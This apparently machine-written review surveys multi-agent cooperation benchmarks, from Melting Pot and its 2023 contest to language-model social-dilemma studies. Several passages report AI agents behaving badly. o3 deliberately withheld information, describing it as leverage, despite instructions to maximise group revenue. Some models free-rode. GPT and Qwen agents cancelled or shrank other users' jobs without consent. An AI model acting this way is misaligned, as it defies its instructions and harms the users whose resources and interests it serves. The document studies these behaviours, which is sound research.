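Melting Pot is a test suite that includes both common-interest and mixed-motive games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 small video games for two to sixteen players. Some are kitchens modelled on Overcooked, some are contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and many are social dilemmas. In all of them, trained agents have to play with others they did not encounter in training.

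### How a test works

1. Researchers train a group of agents in one of the games, using any method they like. These are the focal agents.
2. The test gives some of the seats to background players, which the focal agents never met in training. Leibo and colleagues trained these players in advance to behave in particular ways. Some, for example, help with a shared task only if others are already helping.
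3. The test fills the remaining seats by drawing focal agents at random.
4. Everyone plays, usually for 1,000 time steps. The focal agents can react to what they see, but their training is over.
5. The score is the average reward of the focal players:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here $m$ is the number of focal players and $R_i$ is the total reward of player $i$. The background players' rewards don't count.

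A scenario combines a game with a set of background players, and the first version of Melting Pot had about 85 scenarios. Focal agents are in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others. In a third kind, copies of a single focal agent fill every player slot, which shows what happens if everyone behaves the same way. Agents that rely on a fixed division of labour tend to do badly in these tests, because focal agents are drawn at random and the draw may leave out the agent that usually does a certain job.

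To compare results across games, Leibo and colleagues rescale the scores so that the worst agent in each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. The agents include one that acts at random and one trained directly on the scenario.

### A kitchen and a polluted river

In one of the kitchens, a counter separates four cooks so that none can prepare a dish alone. A visitor that acted at random earned 198.6 points there while three competent cooks did the work, so the cooks evidently share the reward. A lazy cook earns as much as a busy one, but no cook can gain at the others' expense, and one who blocks the others loses points along with them.

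Clean Up is a social dilemma for seven players. Each player earns a point for every apple it collects. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and stop growing if it gets too dirty. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, and earns nothing for cleaning. So each player does best if it keeps collecting apples while others clean. A player can also fire a beam that removes a rival for 50 steps, which leaves more apples for everyone else.

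Two cleaners at a time are usually enough. If the players shared a reward, they would only have to settle who goes to the river, but their rewards are separate, so each would rather someone else went.

The kitchens were too hard for the agents that Leibo and colleagues trained, all of which scored 0 when they played with each other. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) found in *Melting Pot 2.0* that an agent acting at random did better than any trained agent when it joined competent cooks, because it stayed out of their way.

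### Individual reward and group reward

Leibo and colleagues used three reinforcement learning algorithms, called A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. They trained agents with each algorithm in two ways. Some agents maximised their own reward, while others maximised the average reward of the whole group, which amounts to a shared reward. Overall, the group-reward agents did worse in unfamiliar company, but the results varied a lot between games. These are scores from three of the dilemmas, averaged over the three algorithms:

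| Game | Company | Own reward | Group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Training partners only | 7.2 | 20.5 |
| | Six focal agents, two defectors | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| | One focal agent, seven cooperators | 26.8 | 5.7 |
| Stag Hunt | Training partners only | 28.7 | 31.0 |
| | One focal agent, seven stag hunters | 32.7 | 18.5 |
| | One focal agent, seven hare hunters | 25.3 | 4.2 |
| Clean Up | Training partners only | 0.0 | 99.4 |
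| | Four focal agents, three who never clean | 0.0 | 16.9 |
| | Three focal agents, four who mostly clean | 234.2 | 341.8 |
| | Seven copies of one focal agent | 0.3 | 17.0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, group-reward agents playing among themselves earned almost three times as much as the others. When two defectors joined six group-reward agents, the group-reward agents' average score fell from 20.5 to 6.4. The own-reward agents scored the same with or without the defectors.

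Leibo and colleagues explain that agents trained on group reward learn only to cooperate, so defectors can exploit them. Such an agent meets few defectors in training because its partners are learning to cooperate too. Even plenty of experience with defectors would not teach it to defend itself because, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with summed payoffs described earlier, cooperating with a defector earns the pair more than defecting in return.

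But exploitation can't explain all the results. In the Stag Hunt, group-reward agents scored much lower than own-reward agents even when everyone around them hunted stags. The lazy-agent problem may be one reason, since a lazy agent that visits strangers is scored only on what it earns itself.

The score also counts exploiting others as a success. The own-reward agents got 26.8 among seven cooperators largely by defecting against them. The rules make defecting especially rewarding, because the player who earns less from an encounter usually leaves the game for 200 steps, while the winner can move straight on to another player. Leibo and colleagues found that background players, whose rewards the score leaves out, generally earned more alongside group-reward agents, except in the kitchens and in some games about chemical reactions.

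Clean Up was the clearest success for group reward. Own-reward agents earned nothing when playing among themselves, and scored only when background players did the cleaning. Group-reward agents learned to clean the river, but they did far worse with three players who never cleaned, and when every player was a copy of the same agent. The second result suggests that some agents had specialised in cleaning and others in eating.

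Leibo and colleagues trained each kind of agent only once per game, so chance could have affected individual scores. Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison with three training runs per game, after the suite had grown to over 50 games and 250 scenarios. Group-reward agents again did worse overall, but they did best in Clean Up, in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and in two games where players can destroy a shared orchard by picking too many apples. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that to do well throughout Melting Pot, an agent would have to balance its own interests and the group's according to the circumstances.

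### Groups with mixed preferences

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, studied groups whose members differ in how much they value others' rewards. They describe the division of rewards between player $i$ and the rest of its group as an angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the player's own reward and $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others. The angle is 0° if the player gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others on average, and 90° if it gets nothing while they get something. Each agent has a target angle $\theta^*$ and learns to maximise

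$$U_i = r_i - w\,|\theta^* - \theta|$$

where $w$ sets how much the target matters. A selfish agent has a target of 0° and an altruistic one a target of 90°.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in random groups of five. One game was a version of Clean Up. The other, HarvestPatch, has patches of apples that never grow back once someone eats the last apple in the patch. In uniform populations, every agent had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. These are some of the results, where an equality of 1 means that everyone earned the same and 0 means that one agent earned everything:

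| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | Equality | Clean Up: total reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All altruistic | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruistic populations earned high total rewards but divided them very unequally. Most agents worked for the others' benefit, while a few specialised in collecting the apples. The median reward, which a few rich agents can't raise, was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones: 27.8 versus 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Clean Up.

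McKee and colleagues take the higher medians as a sign that agents in mixed populations learned more general skills. But they tested agents only within their own populations, so the results don't show how the agents would perform with unfamiliar ones. The results also leave unclear how much the variety itself helped. No uniform population had a target of 75°, so one with a high but not extreme concern for others might have done just as well. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped a little in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but made no clear difference in Clean Up.

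### The 2023 contest

In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report on a competition that used four of the games. Two were Clean Up and an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In the third, berries grow faster if everyone plants the same colour, but players prefer different colours. In the fourth, players claim territory and can remove each other from the game. Teams practised on 22 public scenarios, and the final ranking used 51 others. Eight of the 23 finalists beat the best earlier method.

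The winning team used no machine learning and wrote a separate set of rules for each game, which the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes. In the territory game, the team's agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing a harmless beam. Any neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a stranger, and the agents attacked it when they could reach it. In Hanabi, a private code like this makes it harder to work with strangers, but here it helped the agents identify them as enemies.

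In Clean Up, the winning agents first lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water went to clean it, and each returned to the orchard once it had seen enough other players in the river. This worked well with background players that clean only when others do, because the agents could prompt them to start cleaning and then go back to eating apples. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents tended to defect.

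The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote others' welfare. But the ranking counted only the focal agents' rewards, and Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background players with little. The problem was worst among the hand-written programs. In one game, two focal agents removed the only background player and divided the territory between themselves. The two highest-ranked teams also did very well in a few games and badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams game by game, used more varied scenarios and included other measures of welfare.

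Another of the top six teams trained its agents on the sum of their rewards, using a method related to QMIX. The agents behaved badly in some games because they had no competitors in training. The team added selfish players to the training for Clean Up and reports that this improved performance. Training on a shared reward can evidently be useful in a mixed-motive game if the agents also meet players who don't share it. The team also used hand-written strategies in some other games, so its overall rank is weak evidence of how well the training method works.

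### A reanalysis from 2025

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, examined whether the best contest entries had won by cooperating. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it required, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels and estimated how well each entry coped with each one. Their model predicts an entry's score in a scenario as

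$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the entry's ability at skill $j$ if the scenario requires that skill, and a general success rate $\rho$ if it doesn't. Because the model multiplies these numbers, an entry can't make up for a missing skill with another one.

The highest-scoring entries stood out mainly for a high $\rho$, meaning they did well when a scenario didn't require these skills. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leaders gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought little benefit.

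The evidence for this is indirect. Some of the skills were needed in only a few scenarios, so the estimates are uncertain. The model also doesn't account for which game each scenario comes from, so a team that had mastered one game could get a high $\rho$ for that reason alone. Still, the result fits what Trivedi and colleagues saw in recordings of the matches.

Researchers can also use Melting Pot without testing how agents deal with conflict. For example, *CoDreamer* (2024), which presents a method for agents that communicate, used four of the games, including two kitchens, but gave every player the sum of all rewards and left out the scenarios with strangers. This made the games tests of teamwork with a shared reward, like SMAC.

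Most of this evidence comes from old learning methods. A3C dates from 2016, V-MPO and OPRE from 2020, and the contest entries from 2023. Small technical changes can also change the rankings. A3C was the weakest of the three algorithms in 2021 but the strongest in 2022, which Agapiou and colleagues attribute mainly to a new component that rescales rewards. They didn't tune the algorithms carefully and describe the scores as a rough guide to what standard methods can do.

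Even the rescaled scores can be misleading. In a coin-collecting game, none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate, yet they all seemed to do well because the random agent did so badly. The contest's organisers have since moved on to agents built from language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) also tests these agents with unfamiliar partners.

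## Language models with separate rewards

Researchers can tell language models to work for their group and still record each model's earnings separately. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) did this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a game in which models lose nothing by helping each other.

Ten copies of a model work as agents for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. At the start, they hold different shares of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. It can also send a false value, which halves what the recipient earns for the task but doesn't reduce the sender's earnings.

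If agent $i$ submits $x_{i,t}$ tasks in round $t$ and each task earns $r$, its own revenue and the group's revenue are

$$R_i = r \sum_t x_{i,t}, \qquad W = \sum_i R_i$$

Sending a piece can raise $W$ but doesn't change the sender's $R_i$. The prompt instructs every agent to maximise $W$ and to cooperate, but also includes a board listing each agent's revenue. An agent that follows the instruction should share everything, and a purely selfish agent has no direct reason to share or to refuse. An agent would withhold pieces only if it wanted to beat the others or hoped to trade.

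The best strategy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as possible. Each pair of tasks then takes two rounds, so the group should finish about $10 \times 2 \times 10 = 200$ tasks. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204.

### Unwilling or unable

A low score could mean that agents wouldn't share or that they couldn't manage the work. To separate these, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requests every missing piece, so the agents only have to reply and submit. In the other, software answers every request truthfully, so the agents only have to ask and submit. These are the results as a percentage of the best strategy's score:

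| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

o3 did almost perfectly when software sent the replies, so it could do the work. It did very badly when it had to send them itself. Its private notes also suggest that it held information back on purpose. About 39% of them mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, since it answered requests well but was poor at making them.

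The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling because it reached only 17% when software made the requests. But it reached 50% in the normal game, where it also had to send its own replies, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. With automated requests, it also failed to submit 39% of the tasks for which it had every piece. It may have received more requests than it could handle.

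When agents earned $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of what they earned for a task, o3's total rose from 34 tasks to 100. The payment gave selfish agents a reason to share, but agents could also infer from it that sending was worthwhile, so it may have worked partly as an instruction. Explaining the best strategy without paying for sharing raised o3's total to 63. For GPT-5-mini, the other model classed as unwilling, the explanation worked better than the payment (157 tasks against 137).

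Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's score and its general ability, as measured by its rating on the website Chatbot Arena (r = 0.16). They tested only eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, so they could easily have missed a real relationship.

### o3 in Hanabi

o3 was among the best language models in the Hanabi tests by Ramesh and colleagues. It is tempting to conclude that o3 cooperates well when a team has one score and badly when each agent has its own.

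Comparing the two studies can't establish this, because they differ in much more than the scoring. The Hanabi models picked one move at a time from a list, while Yadav and colleagues' agents worked in groups of ten and wrote free-form messages. The second set-up may have been harder for o3 for reasons unrelated to whose revenue counted. In the normal game, for instance, o3 failed to submit more than half of the tasks for which it had every piece.

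In another version of their game, Yadav and colleagues hid the other agents' revenues. o3's total rose only from 34 tasks to 42, and a larger gain would be expected if the separate scores had been the main problem. However, this version also removed public notices and the agents' records of their own earlier thoughts, so it didn't isolate the effect of hiding revenues. A better test would replace the list of revenues with the group's total and keep everything else in the prompt.

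### Paying into a common pool

Agents in that game gain nothing directly by refusing to help. In the public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, they do. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's $N$ members, so an agent that contributes $c_i$ earns

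$$\pi_i = (20 - c_i) + \frac{1.6 \sum_j c_j}{N}$$

If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that contributes a token gets about 0.23 tokens back. It loses about 0.77 tokens, while the group gains 0.6.

Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group without sanctions and a group with them. In the group with sanctions, each member gets 20 more tokens and can spend them to reward or punish other members. Each token spent either gives another member one token or takes three away. These members therefore face the second free-rider problem that Baumann describes.

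The last column of this table is the percentage of choices in which an agent contributed five tokens or fewer:

| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
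| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make models more cooperative and may make them less so. The o1 models behaved very differently from the four ordinary models, but they also differ from them in many ways besides reasoning. The three o3-mini settings are a fairer comparison because they use the same model, and free-riding didn't rise steadily with reasoning effort across them. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode and usually contributed about half its tokens. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

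The prompt also didn't tell the agents what to aim for. o1-mini explained its choices in terms of its own payoff, while Llama-3.3-70B wrote about increasing the project's earnings as well as its own. The models may therefore have differed in how they interpreted the goal rather than in how well they could cooperate.

Every model also used rewards more often than punishments to enforce cooperation, whereas people did the opposite in the experiment on which the researchers based the game.

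### Contracts, mediators and reputations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the uncertainty about goals by telling each model to maximise its own points. It tested six models in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game in which two sellers can undercut each other, and one in which an investor must trust a partner to share the returns.

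The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. Free-riding therefore doesn't require a reasoning model, at least when the instructions tell models to act selfishly.

The researchers then added four mechanisms that can make cooperation pay even for a selfish player:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and remember what happened in the last three rounds.
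- **Reputation:** players change partners each round but see a record of what their new partner did before. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both use it, but defect on behalf of a player who uses it alone.
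- **Contract:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a player who defects alone pay the cooperator 2. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does, so each player should cooperate.

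The models had to design the contracts and mediators themselves. Each proposed one, and the players voted on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested the models in a Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by abandoning a partner who hunts the stag. In the table below, scores in the dilemmas run from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 5 points if everyone hunts the stag.

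| Mechanism | Four dilemmas | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.67 |
| Contract | 80% | 4.33 |
| Mediation | 70% | 4.71 |
| Repetition | 59% | 4.79 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 4.96 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 4.89 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediation, repetition and the fuller form of reputation each allow rational players to sustain full cooperation in the dilemmas. The large differences between these mechanisms therefore reflect how the models used them. With reputation, for instance, models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet.

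The researchers also simulated users who kept switching to the models that earned the most. The gain from cooperation shrank from 7% to 2% without a mechanism, but rose to 99% or more with repetition, mediation or contracts. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff, so this cooperation depends on the incentives staying in place.

The Stag Hunt results help show whether coordination skills carry over to conflicts of interest. The four kinds of mechanism ranked in the opposite order from the dilemmas, with reputation best and contracts worst. One likely explanation is that a hunter only needs to know that a partner will turn up, which a good record can show. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can also gain by exploiting a partner with a good record. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated the most in the dilemmas but scored lowest in the Stag Hunt. It sometimes chose at random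 to stay unpredictable, so some of its cooperation may have been accidental.

The Stag Hunt is only one coordination game, and its players don't share a reward. The gap between repetition and mediation was also small. But the same models played both kinds of game under similar instructions, so this is a better comparison than one between o3's Hanabi scores and its results in a different study.

### Negotiating in words

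The players in these dilemmas mostly chose from a short list of actions. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports on a 2024 contest in which agents had to handle longer situations by talking. In one, friends who prefer different pubs try to meet at the same one, a problem similar to Bach or Stravinsky. In another, workers can win higher wages if enough of them strike, but each striker loses pay. The others involve haggling over prices, an alliance between two villages, and a reality show built around games like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

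Twenty-five teams entered agents, all using the same small language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. The agents could therefore differ only in the code the teams wrote around the model. As in Melting Pot, the agents played with unfamiliar partners.

The average score was 0.43, where 1 was the best possible result, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent from the organisers. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a situation required persuasion, negotiation, following conventions, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents outperformed the baseline mainly at persuasion, which neither Hanabi nor the standard Overcooked kitchens test.

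The listed weaknesses also included coordination, so the agents' problems weren't limited to conflicts of interest. Some agents lost track of their goals, a failure the organisers often attribute to the underlying model. A stronger model might therefore do much better.

### One agent for each user

The most practical version of the problem arises when several people send their own assistants to share something. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared groups in which each user has a separate agent with a single coordinator that serves everyone. They used newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in four settings:

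- Researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers want their changes merged before a deadline, but there isn't time for all of them.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so someone else's appointment has to move.
- Friends place a joint food order or book a trip, and one of them has a special request.

The coordinator did better than separate agents in every setting. With Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result for the computing budget, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. In the joint orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often.

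Agents participated less as groups grew. In the computing task, 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents acted in groups of four, but only 25% did in groups of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Groups usually scored higher in runs with this interference, so a group score alone can hide behaviour that users would object to.

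Giving each user a separate agent also splits up the information, so the users' conflicting interests don't explain the whole gap. The clinic results partly separate the two causes. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's separate agents succeeded in 92.8% of cases and its coordinator in 96.8%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the separate agents succeeded in 56.9% and the coordinator in 92.6%. The patients competed for appointments in both versions, so scattered information evidently caused most of the gap for this model. But for Opus 5, the gap was large in both versions.

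Messages also often arrived too late. In the joint orders and bookings, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had received it before acting only about half to two thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that stopped agents from checking out before they had read their messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these cases then succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the rule.

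At the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients and act on information from other callers raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3% without those instructions. The instructions did not change what the users wanted, so much of the failure was a coordination problem that a team with a shared reward could also have.

Paliskara and colleagues didn't test separate agents whose users all wanted the same thing. Such a group would have the same scattered information and delayed messages as the existing groups but no conflict, so comparing them would show how much harm the conflict does.

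The other studies of language models described here also lack such a comparison. A direct test of whether teamwork carries over would have the same models play the same game twice, once for the group's total and once for their own earnings, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Yadav and colleagues' game would suit this well, since its instructions already set the group's total as the goal. Melting Pot includes both kinds of game, but researchers train new agents for each one. Its scores therefore compare training methods and don't show whether an agent that has learned to work in a team can also handle a conflict.
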